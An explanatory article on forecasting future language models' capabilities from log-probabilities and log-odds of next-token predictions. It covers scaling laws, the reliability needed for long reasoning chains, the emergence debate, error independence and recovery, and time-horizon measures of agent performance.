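# Using log-odds of next-token predictions to estimate the capabilities of future language models: method, assumptions and limits

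## What next-token probabilities are and how a forecast is built on them

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Chatbots use these probabilities to produce their replies. Researchers also use the probability a model assigns to a right answer to measure how close the model is to giving that answer, even when it almost never does. Several proposed forecasting methods use such probabilities from a series of existing models and extend the trend to models that nobody has trained yet. The probabilities may be for the correct option in a multiple-choice test, a solution written by an expert, or ordinary text. All of these methods use the same few quantities and rely on much the same assumptions.

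### From a context to a token

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note that most English tokens are roughly whole words, while other languages break into smaller pieces. Their German example of 12 words has 27 tokens. For each token in its vocabulary, the model computes a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

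Real vocabularies are much larger. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Calvin University's teaching notebook *Logits in Causal Language Models* runs it on several prompts. After "To be or not to", GPT-2 gives "be" a probability of 96.4%. After "This weekend I plan to", the top token is "go" at 5.8%, followed by "take" at 5.3%. People plan all sorts of things for a weekend, so the low figure doesn't indicate a weak model. A token's probability depends on both how good the model is and how many plausible continuations the text has, and a forecaster who wants to measure ability has to separate the two.

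To generate text, software picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A model's success rate on a task therefore depends on a setting the user chooses, so a forecast of success rates has to hold that setting fixed.

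### Log-probability, loss and log-odds

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In the textbook example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then has probability 0.77, so "all the" has probability 0.34 (own arithmetic). For a page of text, the product has hundreds of zeros after the decimal point. Researchers therefore work with the log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of the probability and is measured in nats. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log-probability of "all the" is −0.82 for "all" plus −0.26 for "the", or −1.08. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text.

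Cross-entropy loss, usually just called "loss", is the average negative log-probability per token that a model gives to real text. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, adjusts the model to lower this number. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next tokens is about 13.5% (own arithmetic). Because the average is per token, it depends on how the text is split into tokens. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is best compared between models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits the text.

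The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Probability p | Odds | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | −0.105 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | −0.010 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | −0.001 | 6.91 |

When a probability p is close to 1, its logarithm barely changes as p rises further, but the log-odds increase by about 2.3 each time the failure rate falls tenfold. Log-odds are therefore the better scale for measuring reliability. When p is close to 0, the two scales give nearly the same value. At p = 0.001, both are about −6.91. These figures are my own calculations.

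Log-odds are undefined for probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so researchers adjust the probabilities first. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), which compares model probabilities with the words people supply to complete a sentence, adds one millionth to every probability before taking log-odds. The models in that paper gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that about three in four people supplied, which is a reason not to read a next-token probability as a share of human answers.

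Pairwise log-odds compare two particular continuations: the log-probability of one minus that of the other. For single tokens this is simply the difference between their logits, because the sum that softmax divides by is the same for both and cancels out. "All" beats "the" by 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. In a test with right and wrong answers, a positive value means that the model puts the right answer ahead of that one wrong answer. It carries no information about the rest of the vocabulary, and both answers may be wildly improbable. (Statisticians use the word "logit" for the log-odds of a probability. A language model's logits are raw scores, and only differences between them have a meaning in terms of odds.)

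### Why forecasters prefer these scales

Most people care about accuracy, but it is often uninformative for weak models. Suppose one model answers a hard problem correctly once in a million attempts and its successor once in ten thousand. In a test of 100 attempts, the first will almost certainly score zero, and the second will score zero about 99% of the time. Yet the successor's log-odds are −9.2, up from −13.8, which is a third of the way to even odds (own arithmetic). Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress, but with scores near chance instead of zero. With four options, a model that guesses scores 25%, and its score can stay near 25% while the correct option steadily gains probability, as long as some wrong option remains more probable.

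The log-probabilities also follow compute, the amount of calculation used in training, more closely than accuracy does. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, checked this question by question for five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct choice was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The correlation weakens when log-probabilities are converted into accuracy, which is what the forecast is meant to predict.

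### Scoring a text and generating one

An evaluator can get two quite different measurements from the same model. For example, a worked solution to the problem "What is 17 × 24?" is 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408.

To score the solution, the evaluator appends it to the problem, runs the model over the whole text once without generating anything, and records the probability the model gave to each token of the solution. One pass is enough because the model computes its predictions for all positions together. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes this procedure. In an invented example, if the model gives 0.6 to "340", 0.9 to "68", 0.8 to the final "408", and nearly 1 to every other token, the solution has a probability of about 0.43 and a log-probability of about −0.84.

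To test generation, the evaluator supplies only the problem and lets the model write. Now each token rests on what the model itself wrote before. If it draws "350" instead of "340", the addition starts from a wrong number and the answer probably comes out wrong too, unless the model notices and goes back. Scoring never exposes the model to its own mistakes, since the correct earlier steps are always in place. (In training, the same arrangement goes by the name of teacher forcing.)

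Scoring only the reference solution can also underestimate the model. The model might write "17 × 25 = 425, minus 17 is 408", which is right but gets no credit. One idea can be worded in many ways, which Biderman and colleagues call the "Key Problem" of evaluation. This matters for forecasting because, with plain sampling at temperature 1, the chance of a right answer is at least as high as the probability of any one right solution, and it can be far higher.

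The result also depends on what the evaluator scores. The probability a model gives "408" immediately after the question measures something like mental arithmetic. A model that needs to write out the steps will do badly on that measure, even if it solves the problem whenever it can write them out.

Multiple-choice tests often use only scoring. The evaluator scores every option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. Long options tend to score lower because each extra token adds another negative number to the total, so evaluators often divide the score by the option's length in tokens or bytes. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) still uses scoring to test everyday knowledge in six languages, with four options per question. Scoring requires access to the probabilities, and Biderman and colleagues point out that many commercial interfaces do not expose them. An outside forecaster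 may therefore be able to score only openly available models.

### Scaling laws

Forecasting from loss relies on an empirical pattern that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training text and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Such a law is often written as L(C) = E + λ·C^(−η), where C is compute, λ and η are fitted constants, and E is the irreducible loss, the floor that no model could go below. The rest is the reducible loss, which falls in a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050 for compute, using a version of the law without a floor, so ten times the compute reduces the loss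 by only about 11% (own arithmetic). They also wrote that the trend has to flatten before the loss reaches zero. Researchers are still studying why loss follows power laws (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. A fitted law is therefore good evidence about models built much like those used to fit it, but weaker evidence about other models.

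### The recipe, and what each step takes for granted

Put together, the forecasting method has five steps. Individual proposals merge or reorder some of them.

1. Choose a reference: a correct answer, an expert's solution, or a body of ordinary text. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* belongs to the last group, since it works from training loss. The forecaster assumes that the probability of this reference stands for the ability in question. The assumption is shaky where many other texts would have been equally right. It fails altogether if the reference leaked into the training data, because a rising probability then records memorisation.

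2. Score the reference on existing models. Here the assumption is that the score measures the same thing in each of them. Biderman and colleagues show how easily it breaks. On ARC Challenge the older model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% with a prompt in the "cloze" style, where the evaluator scores the text of each answer, and 26.6%, roughly a guesser's score, in the style of the MMLU benchmark, which lists lettered options. The stronger Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% and 81.3%. One format makes the difference between the two models look like moderate progress, the other like a leap from nothing.

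3. Fit a trend against training compute, which researchers usually approximate as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This takes for granted that compute is what moves the score, and that the curve has the shape the forecaster picked. Developers also change their data and methods from one model to the next. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, kept this under control by relating loss to task performance only among models with the same training data.

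4. Convert the score into task success, with a fitted curve from loss to accuracy or, for a long chain of reasoning, with a formula that multiplies the reliability of the steps. The assumption is that a given score goes with the same success rate in every model. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. Across a model's own sampled answers, log-probability and correctness do tend to go together, but the strength and even the direction of the link depend on the dataset. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, base models (those fresh from pretraining) often showed large negative correlations, and models with further training showed small positive ones. A conversion that a forecaster fits on base models may not carry over to the finished product.

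5. Extrapolate to more compute than any model in the fit has had. Both curves, the trend and the conversion, must then hold outside the range that produced them, and future models must resemble past ones in whatever the curves leave out. The conversion seems to be the more demanding of the two. Gadre and colleagues predicted loss for a training run with 300 times the compute of their experiments, but for the average error on a set of tasks they stretched only to a factor of 20.

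The choice of scale in the third step can change the forecast substantially. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, and a model with ten times the compute gives it 0.01. A straight line through the log-odds predicts about 9% after the next tenfold increase and about 50% after the one that follows. A straight line through the log-probabilities predicts 10% and then 100% (own arithmetic). Both lines fit the data exactly and nearly agree on the next model, but they differ widely on the one after that, and with any further compute the log-probability line predicts a probability above one.

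## How reliable each step must be for a long chain to succeed

To forecast whether a model will complete a long chain of reasoning, a forecaster has to calculate the reliability of the whole chain from that of its steps. Suppose the chain has n steps, each step is correct with probability p independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chain then succeeds with probability s = p^n. At 99% reliability per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about four times in 100,000 (own arithmetic). Errors in real chains are not fully independent, so the formula is a first approximation.

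### Solving for the reliability of a step

Solving for p gives p = s^(1/n), the reliability each step needs if the chain is to succeed with probability s. The log-odds version takes a few more lines. Taking logarithms of both sides gives −ln p = (−ln s)/n. In a long chain p is close to 1, and there −ln p is almost the same as the failure rate 1 − p. Each step may therefore fail with a probability of about (−ln s)/n, which puts the odds of success at about n/(−ln s) to 1. The logarithm of these odds is

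log-odds per step ≈ ln n − ln(−ln s).

For a 50% chance of success, −ln s is 0.693, so the second term adds 0.37. The approximation is about 0.03 too high for ten steps and less than 0.004 too high for a hundred. The table gives exact values (own arithmetic).

| Steps in the chain | p for 50% success | Log-odds | p for 90% success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.933 | 2.6 | 0.9895 | 4.5 |
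| 100 | 0.9931 | 5.0 | 0.99895 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.99931 | 7.3 | 0.999895 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.999931 | 9.6 | 0.9999895 | 11.5 |

Making a chain ten times longer requires about 2.3 more log-odds per step, which means cutting the failure rate of each step tenfold. Raising the chain's success rate from 50% to 90% requires another 1.9 per step at any length, as much as making the chain 6.6 times longer. A model that completes 100-step chains half the time can therefore complete chains of only 15 steps 90% of the time (own arithmetic).

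The formula also gives the longest chain a model can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length and write it as H = ln s / ln p, rounded up. They present the result as an illustration, assuming that step accuracy is constant and independent and that the model never corrects itself. They conclude that once p is high, a tiny improvement in it makes the achievable chain much longer, whereas people often use p^n to argue that long tasks are hopeless because errors compound.

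They also calculate the step accuracy a model needs for its horizon to keep doubling. If the horizon is the chain length a model completes 50% of the time, the required accuracy after t doublings is 2^(−1/2^t). Starting from 50%, accuracy must rise to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so the gains shrink and look like diminishing returns. In log-odds, these accuracies are 0, 0.9, 1.7, 2.4 and 3.1, and the increments settle at about 0.7 per doubling (own arithmetic). Steady exponential growth in chain length is therefore nearly a straight line in log-odds, which is why the scale suits this kind of forecast.

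### From compute to chain length

A forecast also requires assuming that the log-odds of a correct step rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If they rise by b for every tenfold increase in compute, the feasible chain length grows by a factor of about e^b. With an illustrative value of b = 1.15, it grows about 3.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, or tenfold for every hundredfold increase.

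A model that completes 100-step chains half the time would complete a 1,000-step problem about once in a thousand attempts. Its success rate would be 11% with ten times the compute, 50% with a hundred times, 80% with a thousand times, and 93% with ten thousand times (own arithmetic). Over the same range, step accuracy would rise only from 99.3% to 99.99%. Success on the whole problem would barely change at first and then rise rapidly, while the log-odds of a correct step would follow a straight line throughout.

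Because the slope b is in an exponent, a small error in it can change the result a lot. The next table starts from the same 100-step model and raises and lowers b by about a fifth (own arithmetic).

| Log-odds gained per tenfold compute | 50% chain after 1,000 times the compute | Compute needed for 10,000-step chains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,500 steps | 130,000 times |
| 1.15 | 3,200 steps | 10,000 times |
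| 1.40 | 6,700 steps | 1,900 times |

An error of 0.25 in the slope changes the forecast length by a factor of about two in either direction after a thousandfold increase in compute. It has a larger effect on the forecast of when a given length becomes feasible, for which the two outer rows differ by a factor of nearly 70 in compute. An error of 0.25 is small for a line fitted to a handful of models.

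The starting error rate is uncertain too, because reliable models make few errors to count. Suppose a model makes seven mistakes in a test of 1,000 steps. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate then runs from about 0.3% to 1.4%, so the length of chain it can complete half the time could be anywhere from about 50 to 250 steps (own arithmetic). Using the model's probabilities helps, because they provide information even about steps it happened to get right.

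A floor under the error rate would limit how long a chain could grow. If one step in a thousand fails however large the model becomes, perhaps because the problem statement is ambiguous, a chain with a 50% chance of success can never exceed about 690 steps (own arithmetic). Data from less reliable models might not reveal such a floor.

### The 2021 exchange

The idea that smooth progress on steps could produce sudden progress on tasks came up in a discussion of what to expect from larger models. The blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, argued that scaling mostly makes abilities already present in small models more robust. On this view, a model goes from seeming to understand something 10% of the time to 11%, and it is very hard to find a point where scale makes an ability appear suddenly. The blogger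 knew of one exception, arithmetic in GPT-3. An addendum mentions two more sudden jumps, at around 100 billion parameters, in preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models.

A reader objected in the comments that performance could jump even if models improved smoothly, because many tasks need a series of correct inferences. In the reader's example of a task of about 100 tokens, a model whose tokens are each acceptable 90% of the time succeeds about 0.003% of the time, a model at 99% succeeds about 37% of the time, and a model at 99.9% succeeds about 90% of the time. The reader also reported experiments in which larger models were dramatically better at solving maths problems in several steps, while single-step accuracy rose more continuously. The reader gave no figures for these experiments, so the argument depends mostly on the worked example.

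Nostalgebraist replied that the argument was new to them, and asked why the quality of ordinary prose improves so gradually when prose is also a chain of many tokens. The blogger suggested two reasons. One odd word does not ruin a text, since words can be more or less odd, and ordinary text is easy enough that even small models get nearly every token acceptably right. The argument therefore matters only while larger models are passing through the range where a particular chain goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. The blogger also wondered whether forcing a model to do any task in many steps could produce a jump in performance.

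A later forum post, *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, used the same formula to argue that gains on long tasks may justify spending on compute even if each extra point of single-step accuracy is expensive. The post originally overstated the maths, and nostalgebraist corrected it in a comment. For a fixed number of steps, the success rate is only a power of single-step accuracy, but the number of steps the model can complete at a fixed success rate grows faster than linearly. nostalgebraist added that the analysis would probably be easier with the log-odds of a step in place of its probability, but did not work this out. The log-odds formula above makes that substitution.

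### Exact answers and per-token errors

Researchers were by then debating the same question under the name of emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolating from small models cannot predict such abilities. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in response that many of the reported jumps in ability came from how researchers had scored the models.

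Their explanation assumes that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, so that the loss is (N/c)^α with a negative α. The probability of the correct token is e^(−loss). If an answer is L tokens long and every token has to match, accuracy is about that probability raised to the power L. This is the formula p^n with tokens in place of steps. For long answers, accuracy stays near zero as model size increases and then rises sharply, even though the loss falls smoothly throughout. A score that gives partial credit, such as the token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer), improves gradually.

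Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped suddenly as model size increased, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance. The researchers then generated more test questions to measure low accuracies, and found that even the small models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^n predicts.

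In another experiment they produced jumps on purpose, similar to what nostalgebraist had wondered about. They trained small models to classify handwritten characters, a task on which accuracy rises steadily with model size. When they counted a success only if the model classified several images in a row correctly, the success rate rose abruptly with model size instead.

The arithmetic tests provide only modest support for using the formula on long chains. Their answers had at most five digits, so they tested the formula with at most five factors, while a forecaster wants to apply it to a thousand. Schaeffer and colleagues also state that their independence assumption is untrue and that a constant error rate per token is "empirically false". They claim only that the resulting curves look like the published ones.

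If a model gets each step right with probability p = e^(−loss), the longest chain it completes half the time is 0.693 divided by the loss per step, so halving the loss doubles the chain. When the loss is small, a power law in the loss is also a straight line in log-odds against log scale. A slope of 1.15 per tenfold increase in compute corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, at which ten times the compute makes the chain 3.2 times as long. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of only 0.050 for loss on ordinary text, at which ten times the compute would lengthen the chain by 12% (own arithmetic). Much of the loss on ordinary text comes from places where several continuations are good, so it is a poor proxy for the failure rate of a reasoning step. The forecast chain length therefore depends heavily on measuring the slope for reasoning steps rather than for ordinary text.

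Critics have disputed what the smooth curves show. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that token edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one token wrong, yet it is off by 7,000. This objection is less serious for a forecaster, who uses the partial-credit score only to calculate the exact-match score. Wei's reply in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* raises a more serious problem. He considers it an open question how well smooth measures can predict exact-match performance, and gives the example of transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink. If the per-token measure bends, extrapolating it in a straight line gives the wrong per-token probabilities to multiply together.

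The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a task to a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jumping height improves gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Reasoning often requires many successes in sequence, so gains on real tasks can be genuinely abrupt even when the component skills improve smoothly. People also may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable components until they have solved it, and without that division they have no number of steps, n, to put into the formula. This seems right, and it limits the method mainly to problems for which someone can already write down a solution, or at least estimate its length.

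### A token is not a step

In the 2021 example and the 2023 model, n is the number of tokens, but a chain of reasoning consists of steps, and a step usually takes many tokens. Sinha and colleagues, for instance, define a step in their experiments as looking up a number and adding it to a running total. They count a step as correct if the update is correct, even when the total was already wrong, and count the task as correct only if the model makes no mistakes.

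The size of a step is partly a matter of choice. Ten steps at 99% can be treated as one larger step at 90.4% without changing p^n. Regrouping can, however, break the straight-line assumption. When steps are very reliable, merging ten of them lowers the log-odds by about 2.3 and leaves the slope unchanged. At 50% per step, merging ten lowers the log-odds by 6.9 (own arithmetic). A trend that is straight for small steps therefore curves for large ones wherever failures are common, so a forecaster should fit the trend on steps of the size used in the final calculation.

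Treating every token as an equal step can give a badly wrong estimate for longer texts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates a few key tokens, where the model is more likely to make an error, from the rest, which grammar and context nearly determine. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of an error-free text is (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. In an invented example, a text has 1,000 tokens, 20 of them key, and the error rates are 2% for key tokens and 0.001% for the rest. The text is free of errors 66% of the time. If it is ten times longer but has only twice as many key tokens, the formula gives 40%, whereas treating all tokens alike gives 0.66^10, or less than 2% (own arithmetic). The chance of success therefore depends more on how fast the number of key tokens grows with the length of a solution than on the length itself.

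Scoring only one correct wording underestimates a model's chance of success, as it does for whole solutions, and the error compounds over a chain. Suppose a model gives 30% to one correct wording of a step, 65% to other correct wordings and 5% to mistakes. It gets the step right 95% of the time, but a forecaster who scored only the first wording would estimate 30%. Over ten such steps, the true chance of success is about 60%, while the forecaster's estimate is about six in a million (own arithmetic).

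A forecaster could correct for this understatement if it were constant, but it can grow as models improve and so hide their progress. Suppose a better model halves its mistakes from 5% to 2.5% and keeps the same preferences among the correct wordings. The log-odds of a correct step rise from 2.9 to 3.7, but the log-odds of the one wording rise by only 0.04, because its probability goes from 30% to just under 31% (own arithmetic). A forecaster who extrapolated from the one wording would conclude that reliability was barely improving, when the model could already complete chains twice as long.

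## Whether errors in a chain are independent

The formula p^n is based on the assumptions that every step has the same chance of going wrong and that no error can be corrected later. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same reasoning in a March 2023 slide deck to argue that language models that write token by token are "doomed". If each token has a probability e of leading outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially with length. If e is 1%, an answer of 500 tokens is correct less than 1% of the time (own arithmetic).

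As long as errors are final, the chance of an error-free chain is exactly the product of each step's chance of being correct given that all earlier steps were correct. This holds even if errors are not independent. How the risk is spread over the steps also matters little. If each of a hundred steps fails 1% of the time, all of them succeed 36.6% of the time. If ten steps each fail 10% of the time and the other ninety never fail, all hundred succeed 34.9% of the time (own arithmetic). LeCun's conclusion also depends on two doubtful assumptions, that the total risk grows in proportion to length and that the model never repairs a mistake.

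### Decisive tokens

One reply is that most tokens do not affect whether the answer is correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay*, whose formula gives key tokens a higher error rate than the rest, estimates that 5% to 10% of tokens are key. The estimate is based partly on a study by Fang and colleagues, which found that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. Models' perplexity on those tokens correlated at about −0.96 with their performance on tasks, while perplexity on the other tokens had almost no correlation with it. If the same holds for reasoning, a forecaster would do better to score only the key tokens than to average over the whole text.

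The table compares several ways the number of key tokens might grow with text length, assuming that each key token fails 2% of the time and other tokens never fail (own arithmetic).

| Number of key tokens | Success at 100 tokens | Success at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 83% | about 1 in 80 million |
| Square root of the length | 82% | 13% |
| Five for every tenfold increase in length | 82% | 67% |
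| Never more than ten | 82% | 82% |

*Beyond Exponential Decay* favours the slower kinds of growth, but only as a hypothesis. The 9% figure is a share of the text, and if that share stays constant as the text gets longer, success still falls exponentially, but about 11 times more slowly. The paper acknowledges that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates on the same benchmark. Also, a mistake on a token that depends on distant context would not necessarily ruin the answer.

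Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested more directly whether single tokens decide the outcome. They had GPT-3.5 respond to 30 examples from each of seven tasks. At every token of a response, they substituted each alternative to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%, and had the model finish the text 30 times for each. The mix of final answers shows which answers the model is likely to reach from that point. They then used a statistical test to look for tokens at which the mix changed abruptly.

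One question was about an American actress born on a particular day in 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia". After that, it almost always ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. The test found at least one abrupt change in 27% of responses to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and in 43% of responses to MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. It found one in 63% of responses when the task was to join the last letters of names, and in none when the task was to track coin flips. Some changes came at tokens that looked unimportant, such as an opening bracket. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in a small Llama model, where the single word "loss" changed the likely answer from 3% profit, which was correct, to 3% loss.

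These results support the reply only in part. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that the model finishes a response without drawing a token that would substantially change the mix of final answers. The average was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task, so small risks did add up over a response. However, some of those changes would have been from a wrong answer to a right one, so the chance of a change is not an error rate. The results also come from GPT-3.5, which is an old model.

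The actress question also shows how forecasters can be misled. The model's confidence in its eventual answer was about 40% at the start of the response and close to 100% at the end. If a forecaster lets a model write out its reasoning and then reads off the probability of the final answer, that probability mostly measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, which may have gone wrong much earlier.

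### Recovering from a mistake

Even a low chance of recovering from errors can make a long chain much more likely to succeed. Suppose a model goes off track at 1% of steps and, once off track, has a 10% chance of recovering at each step. At the end of a long chain, it is on track about 91% of the time. Without recovery, a chain of 1,000 steps would succeed about four times in 100,000. If the chance of recovery is only 0.1% per step, the model is on track about 9% of the time in the long run (own arithmetic). A forecaster therefore needs the rate of recovery as well as the rate of errors, but the probabilities a model gives to a correct solution contain no information about recovery.

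In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's chance of success changes along its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, had the model finish it 128 times from each point, and recorded how often the answer was right. They tested six models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Their statistics cover only attempts that ended in the right answer, on problems the model sometimes got wrong.

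The chance of success rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of correct attempts, depending on the model, whereas it would rise steadily in all of them if every step were equally hard and every error final. Between 5% and 41% of correct attempts contained a sharp drop, often where the model followed an unproductive approach. These attempts still reached the right answer, so a sharp drop does not always prevent success. Some may have ended in lucky guesses, since the chance of success stayed near zero until the end in up to 20% of correct attempts. The statistics leave out attempts that ended wrongly, so they cannot be used to estimate how often models recover from a drop.

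Between 36% and 62% of the correct attempts contained a sharp rise in the chance of success within a short stretch of text, which suggests that a few steps account for most of the difficulty. Those steps are not always the ones a person would expect. On one problem, a small model's chance of success barely improved after it got through the part that looks hardest, and the main obstacle was the simple calculation that remained. A forecaster who divides a solution into steps by eye could easily misjudge which steps are hard.

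Another way to recover from errors is to make many attempts and take the most common answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites an experiment in which this raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points. It works when the attempts fail in different places, but not when the model lacks a fact it needs, because then every attempt fails in the same way.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

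Five of the seven models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99%, half of its runs would have gone 69 turns without a mistake (own arithmetic). Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong totals and measured accuracy on turn 100. Models did somewhat worse than on the first turn even when all the earlier answers were right. This drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But accuracy on turn 100 fell as the number of wrong answers in the history rose, and increasing model size did not fix this effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

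Self-conditioning makes recovery from a mistake less likely, but it cannot explain the first mistake in a run, because the history is correct until then. In an expert's solution the history is always correct, so its score can give a fair estimate of the chance of a flawless run and still greatly overestimate how well the model does after a mistake.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue the pattern in their context, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns may have helped. Telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, while hiding older turns from them worked well. Majority voting helped only slightly, in contrast to the GSM8K result.

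Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one turn. Without it, none of the models tested could reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, the log-odds of getting each step right would be 9.2, 7.6 and 6.3 (own arithmetic). These are effective rates, since a model may correct a mistake before answering.

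The running total is an artificial task, but Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. They judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in the three tests resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear in such tasks whether a given step was right.

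Success also fell faster than p^n predicts in a test of multiplication. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) discusses a result by Dziri and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 59% with 3-digit numbers to 4% with 4-digit numbers. Long multiplication needs nine one-digit products in the first case and 16 in the second. With a constant error rate per product, accuracy would have fallen only to about 39% (own arithmetic). The longer problem must have contained steps on which the model made more errors, or combinations of steps it could not handle.

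### Long tasks and the constant-hazard model

For a task that takes hours, nobody can count the steps or say in advance what they are, so researchers use the time a person would need instead of the number of steps. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter.

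Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the decline in success with task length could be explained by a model having the same small chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate would then halve each time the task gets longer by the 50% horizon. This is p^n with minutes in place of steps, and it implies that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 of the 50% horizon. METR's 80% and 50% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. He also judged that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, though he did no formal comparison.

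The constant-hazard model fit human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would therefore give a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, which last eight half-lives (own arithmetic), but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mix people of different ability.

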